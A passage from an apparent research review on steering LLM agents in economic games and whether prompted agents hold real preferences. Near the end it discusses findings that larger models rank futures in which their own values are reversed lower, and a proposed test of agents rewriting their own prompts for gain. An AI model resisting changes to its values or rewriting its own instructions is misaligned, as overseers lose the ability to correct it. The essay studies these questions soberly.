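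The case against prompting is mostly untested in repeated games. Bin Tareaf, Gao and Raffo, and Teo all compared agents with people, but they used default prompts or simple variations not fitted to human play. The collective-risk experiment used no personas. The two studies that tried to steer agents with personalities, by Sakai and colleagues and by Huynh and colleagues, did not compare the agents' play with human play.

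None of these researchers searched for prompts that reproduce a whole human trajectory. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) searched through personality descriptions in the prisoner's dilemma by treating them as genes in an evolving population, but they did so to study how cooperation evolves. Na and colleagues came closer by drawing profiles from records of many rounds of human contributions. The best of these profiles greatly improved their agents' predictions in public goods games.

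A full search would be harder than fitting a mixture to a one-shot game. In a one-shot game, researchers can run each prompt separately and then adjust the weights. In a repeated game, what an agent does in round five depends on who else is in its group. The 360 codes that Xie and colleagues wrote for the public goods game could form about 712 million different groups of four, so researchers would have to sample groups and run them. They could then look for the weights w that minimise the total distance over ten rounds,

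L(w) = Σ W(P_t, Q_t(w)), summed over rounds t = 1 to 10,

where P_t is the distribution of human contributions in round t and Q_t(w) is the agents' distribution.

Agents could get a perfect score without reacting to one another as people do. If their prompts told them to start at various amounts and give less each round, they could follow the human curve while ignoring what the others gave. Researchers could test for this by placing the fitted agents among scripted partners whose contributions rise. Conditional cooperators would raise their contributions too, while agents following a schedule would keep cutting theirs.

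## Changing the model instead of the prompt

A prompt changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes from the text, but not its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can also change the activations directly, or change the weights by training the model further. Both methods can greatly alter how a model plays economic games, though most of the researchers who have tried them in such games were not aiming to make models play as people do.

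### Finding and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to shift behaviour while the prompt stays the same. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in one trait, for example a prompt for a generous player and one for a selfish player.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the selfish activations from the generous ones and average the differences over all pairs. The result is the vector v.
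4. While the model answers a new, neutral prompt, add a multiple of v to its activations h at that layer: h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards generosity and a negative one towards selfishness. Real layers have thousands of numbers per token, but suppose a layer had only two, which were (3, 1) after the generous prompt and (1, 2) after the selfish one. Then v = (2, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 would turn a neutral (2, 2) into (3, 1.5).

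Researchers also have to choose where in the text to record the model's activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the paired texts end in different answer letters, A or B, and the activations are recorded at that letter. Others record them at the end of the prompt or average them over a whole reply.

### A vector for giving

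Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, built a vector from the dictator game in Llama 3.1 8B, using two prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away an average of 49.1% of its money with the generous prompt, 22.1% with the selfish prompt and 46.4% with neither, so most of the contrast comes from the selfish prompt.

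They broke down the difference in activations with a sparse autoencoder and used only part of it. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed direction, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. The dictionary they used, OpenSAE, has more than eight million features across the model's 32 layers.

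To find the relevant features, the researchers measured how far the generous–selfish difference pointed along each one. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, such as $20 instead of $100, or "egoistic" instead of "selfish". They took the top 2,048 of the features that ranked highly and pointed the same way every time. From these they selected 655 that were relatively more active either in quick judgements, such as whether a sentence is positive, or in multi-step reasoning, such as school mathematics.

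The reasoning features had the largest effect on giving. Keeping the generous prompt but replacing these features' values with those from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with the quick-judgement features lowered it by only 1.0 point.

The vector for each layer combines the selected features:

f = Σ Δf(i) · d(i),

where d(i) is the direction of feature i and Δf(i) is how much more active it is under the generous prompt than the selfish one. The researchers then added αf to the activations under a neutral prompt. As α rose from −3 to 3, gifts moved from near zero towards an equal split.

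The same vector also shifted choices in other games. In the trust game, the average investment was 16.4% of the endowment without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Positive steering raised contributions in the public goods game and, in the ultimatum game, both the proposer's offers and the smallest offer the responder would accept. Negative steering lowered all three.

The responder's change is hard to describe as altruism, since a generous responder would accept less, not demand more. A concern for equal shares would explain it better. The vector might also simply push the model toward larger numbers, since the "generous" answer in all these games is a larger number. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three short puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball that costs $10 less than a bat when the two together cost $12. Steering barely changed the answers. This is useful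 evidence, but each puzzle has a correct answer, so the model may be harder to steer on them than on a free choice about money. Asking players how much they want to keep would be a better test, because a generous answer would then be a smaller number.

No single setting of the vector could make this model match people in both the dictator game and the trust game. Without steering, the model gives more than people do in the dictator game (46.4% against 28%) but invests much less in the trust game (16.4% against about half). Negative steering would bring its gifts closer to people's but move its investments further away, and positive steering would do the reverse.

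### When steering goes too far

A vector can also come from texts unrelated to the games. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built one for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B from 50 everyday moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers. The model answered each dilemma under five altruistic and five selfish prompts, and they used another model's ratings to select pairs of answers that were different enough. Adding three times the resulting vector raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55.

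Steering the model toward selfishness worked poorly. Moderate negative steering made it slightly more selfish, but stronger steering increased its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model. At extreme strengths, the reasons the model gave stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

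The model's words also failed to match its choices at milder steering strengths. With a vector for forgiveness, the model that rated its replies scored them as more forgiving, but the steered model became more cautious in a trust game against a partner who had betrayed it before. It talked about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30. A researcher who judged the agent by its explanations would have concluded that the steering had worked.

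Sun and Zhang also found that altruistic prompts shift the model's activations in the direction of the altruism vector, so prompting and steering seem to act partly on the same thing inside the model. This overlap is less surprising for Zhang and colleagues' vector, which is the difference between the effects of two prompts.

But one fixed direction may not suit every situation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, sort the recorded activations into clusters and calculate a separate direction for each pair of clusters. The program picks the direction that best fits the current input. They report consistent gains over simpler methods on four tasks. One is a dictator game with two fixed splits, in which they steer the model towards self-interest, competitiveness, dislike of unequal payoffs, or concern for the total.

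### Steering emotions with MetaSteer

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, go further from the fixed vector. They train small additional matrices and add them to the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. If W is one of the original weight matrices, the new one is

W′ = W + λAB⊤,

where A and B are narrow matrices that contain far fewer numbers than W, and λ sets the strength. The added numbers are the same for every input, but their effect on the activations depends on the surrounding text. Jafari and colleagues train them once per model, on pairs of better and worse replies for thousands of concepts, and then use them for concepts that were not in the training data. MetaSteer thus lies between steering and fine-tuning.

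They steered six open models towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness in the dictator and ultimatum games. For each emotion, they checked whether the dictator's gift, the proposer's offer and the responder's acceptance rate changed in the direction that earlier researchers had reported for people. Each of the 15 cases earned two points for agreement, one for an ambiguous change and none for disagreement, for a maximum of 30. The baseline was an emotion prompt from earlier work by Mozikov and colleagues.

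| Model | Emotion prompt | MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 | 17 |

MetaSteer beat the prompt on five of the six models. But an agent whose choices moved up or down at random would score 15 on average, with a standard deviation of almost 4. The prompts averaged 15.2, which is no better than chance, and MetaSteer averaged 17.8, which is only a little better. Even Gemma 2 2B, which scored highest, was well short of a perfect score. The scores also don't measure the size of each change, so an agent could get a perfect score with gifts far from human ones. And since the test covers emotions, it doesn't show how well MetaSteer could make an agent more or less generous on request.

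### Training agents on a utility function

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to make two kinds of player. One chooses actions based only on its own payoff, and the other also takes into account what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

Their main game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A strategy has three parts, because each player is equally likely to move first or second:

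- x₁ is the rate of cooperation when moving first.
- x₂ is the rate of cooperation when moving second, after the first mover has cooperated.
- x₃ is the rate of cooperation when moving second, after the first mover has defected.

Let x be the player's own strategy and ŷ the strategy the player expects from the other. For each possible sequence of moves ζ, let π(ζ) be the player's payoff and η(x, ŷ, ζ) the probability of that sequence. The self-interested player maximises the expected payoff,

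U = Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) π(ζ),

and the moral player maximises

U = (1 − κ) Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) π(ζ) + κ Σ η(x, x, ζ) π(ζ).

The last sum is what the player would earn if the other player used the same strategy. It comes from Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues set κ, the weight on this sum, to 0.5. Both players expect others to cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger, which was 33% of the time for x₁, 28% for x₂ and 11% for x₃.

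In a game with T = 90, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 10, two of the possible strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both use it | Moral utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43.2 | 30 | 36.6 |
| Cooperate first, copy when second | 36.5 | 75 | 55.8 |

The self-interested player therefore always defects, while the moral player cooperates first and then cooperates only with cooperators.

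Each player's training set contained 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. For 320 of them, the researchers chose payoffs that gave the player a different best strategy from other types, such as a pure altruist. Every example included the rules, a worked calculation and the best strategy. The trust and ultimatum games did not appear in training, so they test whether the preferences carry over to other games. In the versions of these two games used here, each player has only two options, such as offering an equal or an unequal split.

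The averages over six sets of payoffs per game were:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Invests | Returns money | Offers equal split | Accepts unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% | 44% | 33% | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| Self-interested persona | 66% | 100% | 34% | 92% | 97% | 85% | 95% |
| Moral persona | 99% | 99% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 52% |
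| Self-interested, fine-tuned | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 56% |
| Moral, fine-tuned | 98% | 89% | 6% | 99% | 88% | 100% | 49% |

Fine-tuning succeeded most clearly on x₂. A self-interested second mover should always defect, and the fine-tuned agent did, whereas the persona-prompted agent almost never defected after the other player had cooperated.

Elsewhere the self-interested agent is less convincing. It always cooperated when moving first, although defecting pays more in five of the six test games under the expectations used in training. Lu and colleagues think this may be because cooperating first was best in many of the training games. In the trust game, it returned money 55% of the time when self-interest requires keeping it. In the ultimatum game, it refused every offer of 15 points, even though a refusal paid only 10. The agent prompted with a persona was much closer to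 self-interest here, accepting 95% of unequal offers. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, came closer still in all three games with neither a persona nor fine-tuning.

The moral agent followed its formula better, at least in the game used for training. When T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, two cooperators get 45 each, but a cooperator and a defector average 50, so the formula favours strategies in which exactly one player cooperates. The moral agent's x₂ fell to 32% in this game, compared with 100% in the other five. In a variant without identity cues, it always defected when moving first and, when moving second, cooperated only after a defection. This strategy has the highest moral utility in this game, though by a tiny margin, and a fixed habit of cooperating could not produce it.

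Such cues still affect an agent after fine-tuning. In the same variant, the self-interested agent returned money in 9% of trust games instead of 55%. Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices as competing firms, under instructions that encouraged either high prices or competition. The difference in instructions changed average prices by $0.31 for GPT-4o and by somewhat less for the fine-tuned agents, $0.25 for the self-interested ones and $0.20 for the moral ones.

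### How much a rewording can do

Lu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's play under the original instructions from the human experiment with its play under a machine-optimised rewording. In the game with T = 90 and R = 45, the rewording lowered x₃ from 1.00 to 0.02, so the model went from always cooperating after the other player had defected to almost never doing so. Over all six games, x₃ fell from 0.95 to 0.02, while x₁ and x₂ hardly changed.

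The rewording brought x₃ close to the human average of 0.06 but left the other two rates about as far from human play as before. It is also unclear which words were responsible. The new text is much shorter and adds an instruction to make decisions that will maximise points. The self-interested persona lacks that instruction but gives the player nearly the same goal, to earn as many points as possible, yet its x₃ was 0.34.

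Lu and colleagues conclude that simple persona prompts change surface behaviour without making the model apply the underlying logic. Their results support this for GPT-4o and the two personas they tried. But the comparison with fine-tuning is uneven, because each persona was a few sentences long with no formula, while the fine-tuned agents had learned from 400 worked solutions. A fairer test would put the formula and several worked examples in the prompt. The researchers accept that more elaborate prompts might work, but they see this as writing the decision rule into the instructions, which is not what they want to study.

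### A different aim from matching people

An agent can follow a utility function perfectly and still play very differently from people. Across the seven rates in the table above, the default GPT-4o differs from people by an average of 43 percentage points. The fine-tuned self-interested agent differs by 38 points and the moral one by 47. Lu and colleagues wanted agents with consistent, known objectives, so neither result counts against their method. They contrast this aim with that of Centaur, which Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on a large collection of human choices to predict behaviour.

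Researchers could use the same method to imitate people if the training examples came from utility functions fitted to human play. Van Leeuwen and Alger's data imply a κ of about 0.10 for people, along with some dislike of being behind and of being ahead. But a model trained on one set of average values would play like a single average person. To reproduce a population, researchers would need several fine-tuned models, or one model trained to play different types on request, and they would still have to choose how much weight to give each type.

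### Choosing between the three routes

| | Prompts | Steering vectors | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any model that accepts text | The model's activations | The weights, or a developer's training service |
| Human data | Choices to fit, if the aim is to match people | None to build the vector; choices to set its strength | None for a chosen utility function; choices to imitate people |
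| Precision | Close fits to whole distributions in one-shot games | A dial for the average, unreliable at the extremes | Strong shifts, with errors even in the training game |
| Transfer between games | Mixed | Consistent direction, but not human amounts | Partial |
| Inspection | Readable text | Features with partly readable meanings | Readable training data, unreadable changes to the weights |

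Whether researchers prompt a model or change it often depends on their access to it. All the steering experiments above used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, because outsiders normally cannot alter a closed model's activations. Lu and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o only because OpenAI offers fine-tuning as a service.

Prompts have the best record for matching a population in a single game. None of the steering researchers tried anything like Xie and colleagues' mixtures of codes, but they could draw a different α for each simulated player and fit the weights to human choices. That would replace thousands of written codes with one adjustable number. It would probably have the same trouble as the codes when the game changed, since Llama's gifts and investments need corrections in opposite directions.

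Steering has an advantage over prompting when a researcher wants to vary one thing in small steps, because the prompt stays identical and no change of wording can influence the result. The vector may still affect more than its name suggests, as the ultimatum responder's higher demands show.

The routes also differ in what a researcher can check. Anyone can read a prompt, but the x₃ result shows that reading it is little help in predicting its effect. Zhang and colleagues looked up which words their features make more likely and found "split" and "equal" for some and "zero" and "minimal" for others. These words give some idea of what the vector contains, but they don't establish whether such features amount to a preference. With a fine-tuned model, a researcher can read all 400 examples and still not foresee that the self-interested agent will turn down 15 points to get 10.

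## Whether a prompted agent has the preferences it displays

A prompt can make an agent give away half its money or keep all of it, and researchers often describe this behavior as altruism or selfishness. Whether the agent prefers the outcomes it chooses depends on what "preference" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "preference"

Economists often mean only a ranking of outcomes that summarises someone's choices. They infer this "revealed preference" from choices under different budgets, and check whether one ranking could produce them all. Suppose a player has 100 points to divide with another person. Under budget 1, each point the player keeps pays $1 and each point given pays the other person $2. Under budget 2, a kept point pays $2 and a given point pays $1. The player chooses as follows:

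| | Player gets | Other person gets | Points kept | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | $80 | $40 | 80 | 20 |
| Budget 2 | $40 | $80 | 20 | 80 |

Under budget 1, the player could have had the $40–$80 split for only 80 points. Turning it down with 20 points to spare implies that the player ranks the $80–$40 split higher. But under budget 2, the player turned down the $80–$40 split, which was also available for only 80 points. If more money is better, no ranking fits both choices.

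The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions. If a chain of choices ranks x at least as high as y, the player must not choose y when x would have cost less. Economists score a set of choices by working out how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. A perfectly consistent player scores 1, and the score here is 0.8.

A player scores 1 by keeping every point or by giving every point away. A one-line program that always keeps everything also scores 1, so a perfect score provides very little evidence about what produces the choices.

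In a more demanding sense, a preference is a disposition that stays the same across wordings and situations. A generous person, in this sense, is generous in more than one game and whether the experimenter calls the money "an endowment" or "a bonus".

A preference can also be a state inside the agent that guides its choices. A typical chess program has such a state. It calculates a score for each position and picks moves that lead to higher scores, so changing the scoring rule changes its play.

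None of these meanings implies that the agent is conscious or that its life can go well or badly. The chess program guides its moves by an internal score, but few people think it enjoys winning.

One can argue from an agent's choices to a preference that guides them as follows:

1. The agent's choices fit a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number and ranks higher numbers above lower ones.
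2. The same function predicts the agent's choices in new games.
3. The best explanation for this is an internal preference that guides the choices.

### Whether the choices fit a utility function

Models do well on the economists' consistency test. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 25 budgets at a time, either to split between two risky accounts or to share with another player. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored at least 0.994 on average, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored between 0.95 and 0.99. People average between 0.86 and 0.98 in comparable tasks.

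Wang and colleagues then assigned the models 14 personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None significantly changed any model's consistency, but in separate tests with economic games, the same personas significantly changed the models' choices in 100 of 280 comparisons. A persona seems to replace one consistent set of preferences with another, although the researchers measured consistency and game play in different tasks.

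Offering a list of options instead of asking for a number also changed play in 11 of 20 comparisons. When Qwen had to make all 25 risky choices in one reply, its consistency fell from 0.98 to 0.74. So the ranking applies to a model with a particular prompt and answer format, not to the model alone.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on a simpler choice. The prompt describes two investment portfolios by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, and the model answers A or B. The researchers fitted this utility function:

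V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = κ(V_A − V_B)

A positive β means the model is risk-averse, and κ measures how strongly differences in utility affect its choices. Suppose portfolio A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The two have equal utility at β = 0.0049. Qwen3 8B, with an estimated β of 0.0031, should choose the riskier B about 66% of the time, while Ministral 3 8B, at 0.0114, should choose A about 69% of the time.

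All twelve models had a positive β. None ranked a portfolio above another that had both a higher return and a lower risk. When a model ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third, it also ranked the first above the third in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed details that should make no difference. When A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put at least 95% of the probability on one of the two letters. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical. But in the open models, the position of the options also determined 14% of choices that involved a trade-off between risk and return, and 42% of choices between portfolios that were about equally good.

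The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third portfolio worse than both A and B should not change the odds of choosing A over B. The odds typically changed by a factor of about three for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about fifteen for Gemma 4 31B. People's choices also shift when experimenters add an inferior option, which weakens this evidence against the models having preferences.

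A more serious problem for some models is that β depends on the wording. The researchers presented the same portfolios in three ways:

| Estimated β | Standard wording | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

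Llama 3.1 8B is one of the most risk-averse models under the standard wording but almost indifferent to risk in the compact list, while Gemma's estimate hardly changes. All twelve models have something like a ranking under a fixed wording. But even within this one task, only some have an attitude to risk that stays stable when the wording changes, so "innate" is too strong a word for the others' preferences.

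Reasoning before answering did not remove the bias towards a letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label "A" was worth as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of return without reasoning and about 14 with it.

### Coherent utilities over states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a much broader claim, that large models have value systems of their own. They compiled 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer. Each state x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

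P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This formula fitted larger models' choices better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models have values "in a meaningful sense" and don't merely repeat opinions from their training data.

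The researchers ask each question in both orders and pool the answers, which hides one kind of incoherence. A model that always answers "A" chooses each state half the time, so it appears indifferent. Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that models often answer this way when two options are close.

In reply, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model has one ranking with noise around it. It uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, under which a model that chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b violated this condition in moral dilemmas, and models remained inconsistent even when the prompt and the order of options were held fixed.

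This is good evidence against a single ranking with equal noise for every outcome, but it does not refute Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The formula then gives a 92% probability of choosing x over y and 58% for y over z, but only 65% for x over z. Choosing between the two accounts requires comparing how well they predict new choices. If several rankings predict better, the model's answers may come from a mixture of points of view.

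Language models' estimates of other people's preferences are also inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a described person would pay for a flight or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the departures were large. A model given a persona has to make similar judgements, because it must work out what the described person wants.

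### Whether the fit carries over to new games

An agent's choice in a game reflects its mistakes and its planning as well as what it wants. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to estimate these separately. Their utility function is

U = a[(1 − b)X + bY] − c|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the agent's money, Y is its partner's money and E is an environmental outcome. The weights a, c and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and b is altruism, the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

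Five further numbers describe how the agent turns this utility into choices:

- how reliably it chooses the better action
- how much it discounts later rounds
- how often it considers only the current round
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it chooses at random

The researchers estimate all of these together, by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable while favouring explanations with few mistakes.

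A two-round game shows how choices can separate motives from planning. Suppose that each token an agent contributes costs it a net 0.5 tokens and gives its partner 0.8, and that the partner copies the agent's first contribution in the second round. An agent that cares only about its own money and plans ahead contributes in the first round, because it loses 0.5 and gets 0.8 back, but not in the second. A selfish agent that considers one round at a time never contributes. An agent that cares equally about both players contributes in both rounds, so only its second-round choice distinguishes it from the selfish planner.

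The researchers had three recent open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) play a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a game about a shared resource. They also gave the models fifteen simpler tests, many of which economists and psychologists use to measure people's social preferences.

Without a persona, all three models weighed their own and their partner's money about equally in the simple dictator-style tests. A researcher who used only those tests would have called them altruists, but in the games their altruism was close to zero. Difficulty with planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the agents earned more for themselves in that round than the simple tests predicted.

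Personas produced a clearer pattern. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 of them, each with a different balance of priorities. For personas meant to have an altruism of 0 or 1, the average estimates from the games were 0.05 and 0.93. Finer differences were harder to produce. Personas meant to give money a weight of one third or one half had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. A persona concerned only with the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

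The estimates also helped predict play in other games. In most cases, a model fitted to one game predicted an agent's choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the agent perfectly pursued its persona's intended goals. This is stronger evidence for the second premise than the earlier results from behavioural codes, which transferred unevenly, or trait profiles, whose held-out predictions were only modestly good.

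However, the researchers transferred estimates of both the agent's preferences and its mistakes, while the rival prediction allowed for almost no mistakes. Some of the advantage could therefore come from accounting for how erratic the agent is. A fairer comparison would combine the persona's intended goals with the same estimates of the agent's mistakes.

The agent also read its persona's text in every game, so an instruction such as "you care only about your own money" may be enough to produce the stable pattern. The researchers used one wording per persona, so it is unclear whether a paraphrase would produce the same weights. The second premise is therefore true enough to be useful for strong personas, but it doesn't show that anything beyond the text persists from game to game.

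### From a good fit to an internal state

Supporting the third premise requires evidence about what happens inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear formulas, to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activations. The probes were more accurate in larger models, and in the largest they were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

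A probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it to choose. A model that has learned how people rank outcomes could contain the same information when it predicts what someone else would say. Intervening on the activations is more informative. Zhang and colleagues' steering vector changed how much a model gave, though it may not represent altruism.

Another question is whether an apparent preference influences anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They repeated the forced choices of Mazeika and colleagues and again found coherent rankings, which predicted 94% of new choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model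 had ranked either high or low.

A panel of other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. Urging the models to do well raised the win rate to 77%, so they were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

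Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not act as desires that motivate behaviour. Attaching a harmful cause to the competition lowered an entry's win rate to 40% against entries with no cause, so the models did not simply ignore the sponsor. This weakens the objection that they treated it as fictional. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to harmful content rather than to the prospect of a bad outcome.

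The result weakens the argument for internal preferences but doesn't refute it. A translator can care about famine relief and still do equally good work for every client. Also, the agent's choice in an economic game directly determines who gets the money, while in the competition the link between better writing and the outcome was uncertain. Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that the agents may lack the feelings that would accompany such motives in people, but an experiment on writing quality can't settle that.

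### The role-play view

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. Because the model continues text, a prompt that describes a character leads it to produce what such a character would probably say. The same model can play a miser in one session and a philanthropist in another. On this view, any preference for money belongs to the miser rather than the model, just as ambition belongs to Macbeth rather than the actor playing him.

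Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the view with the game of twenty questions. A person playing honestly thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a model may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the conversation, it can name a different one each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The researchers therefore describe the model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows.

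An agent with a neutral prompt may be in the same position before its first choice in a game. Different sessions could then produce different players, none of which existed beforehand. This would fit the finding that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. If simple tests and games suggest different characters, it would also explain why the models in Abels and colleagues' study appeared altruistic in the tests and selfish in the games.

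Those who think prompted agents have preferences can reply that people act in roles too. A lawyer may bargain ruthlessly for a client and then give the fee to charity. The lawyer's bargaining still has a goal, and it would be odd to deny this just because the goal came with the job.

But the lawyer also has preferences outside the role, including ones about which jobs to take. For a model, the corresponding question is which preferences remain when the persona changes. Developers train models to play a helpful assistant by default, and this character may limit the others. The drop in quality for harmful causes hints at such a limit. Economic games show less sign of one, since personas moved estimated altruism almost all the way from 0 to 1.

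Another reply is that we should ask about the preferences of the model together with its prompt, not the model alone. GPT-4o alone may prefer neither giving nor keeping, while GPT-4o with a particular prompt reliably prefers one of them. Similarly, few people would object to saying that a chess program on its "aggressive" setting prefers sharp positions, even though another setting would change that.

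I see no serious problem with treating the model and its prompt as one agent, as long as small changes don't turn it into a different one.

That condition is hard to meet. If listing the options changes play as often as a new persona does, the definition of the agent has to include the answer format as well, and a "preference" that disappears when the format changes is only a summary of choices.

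### An agent that can rewrite its own prompt

Suppose an agent's prompt tells it to care only about its own money. It is about to play ten dictator games with $100 each. Before the first game, it can replace its prompt with one that tells it to split money equally. It can expect $1,000 if it keeps the selfish prompt and $500 if it accepts the new one, so an agent that wants money should keep the selfish prompt.

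Suppose an agent with a selfish prompt will play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner who can read its prompt. The partner cooperates only if the prompt commits the agent to cooperating. With the selfish prompt, both players defect and the agent earns 10 points. With a cooperative prompt, it earns 30. An agent that wants points, rather than selfishness for its own sake, should therefore give up the selfish prompt.

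The two offers together distinguish three kinds of agent. An agent that pursues its own earnings keeps the selfish prompt in the dictator games and replaces it in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that just picks whatever sounds selfish keeps it both times. An agent whose default assistant character is stronger than the persona accepts the kinder prompt both times. An agent might also accept the kinder prompt because the offer reads like a request, so half of the trials should start with the kinder prompt and offer the selfish one.

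None of the researchers above gave agents this choice. The nearest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had models rank possible futures, including some in which the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked these futures lower when the reversal affected a stronger preference. The researchers note that this does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. The questions were also hypothetical, and the models had not been given a selfish persona.

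The case raises a difficulty for the view that the model and prompt together form one agent. If a new prompt creates a new agent, the selfish agent has no obvious reason to care about the 30 points, which its successor will earn. Defenders of the view have to explain why the successor's earnings count as the selfish agent's own. They might answer that the same conversation continues.

The role-play view is consistent with the clever pattern, since a shrewd miser would also give up a selfish prompt for 20 more points. But it predicts that the answer depends on whom the question addresses. The miser should respond to an offer made to the miser, but the default assistant should answer if the researcher asks the AI system which character it would like to play next, even with the selfish prompt still in place.

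### Tests that could separate the positions

The positions make different predictions about other experiments as well:

| If the preference is... | The prompt is reworded | A false earlier choice appears in the transcript | A selfish agent may take a generous prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of choices | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction; the answer is new data |
| A stable disposition | Play stays the same | Later play hardly changes | It accepts only if that pays more |
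| An internal state | Play changes only if the state does | Later play changes only if the state does | Altering the state alone changes the answer |
| Part of a role | Play changes if the words suggest another character | Later play follows the false choice | The answer depends on whom the offer addresses |

The false-choice test adapts the idea behind twenty questions. A researcher has an agent with a neutral prompt play a dictator game, edits the transcript so that a gift of $50 becomes $0, and then continues with a trust game. If the agent now returns less money, it is inferring its character from the text. Since an agent might also react to having more money, the edit should change the stated earnings in only half of the trials.

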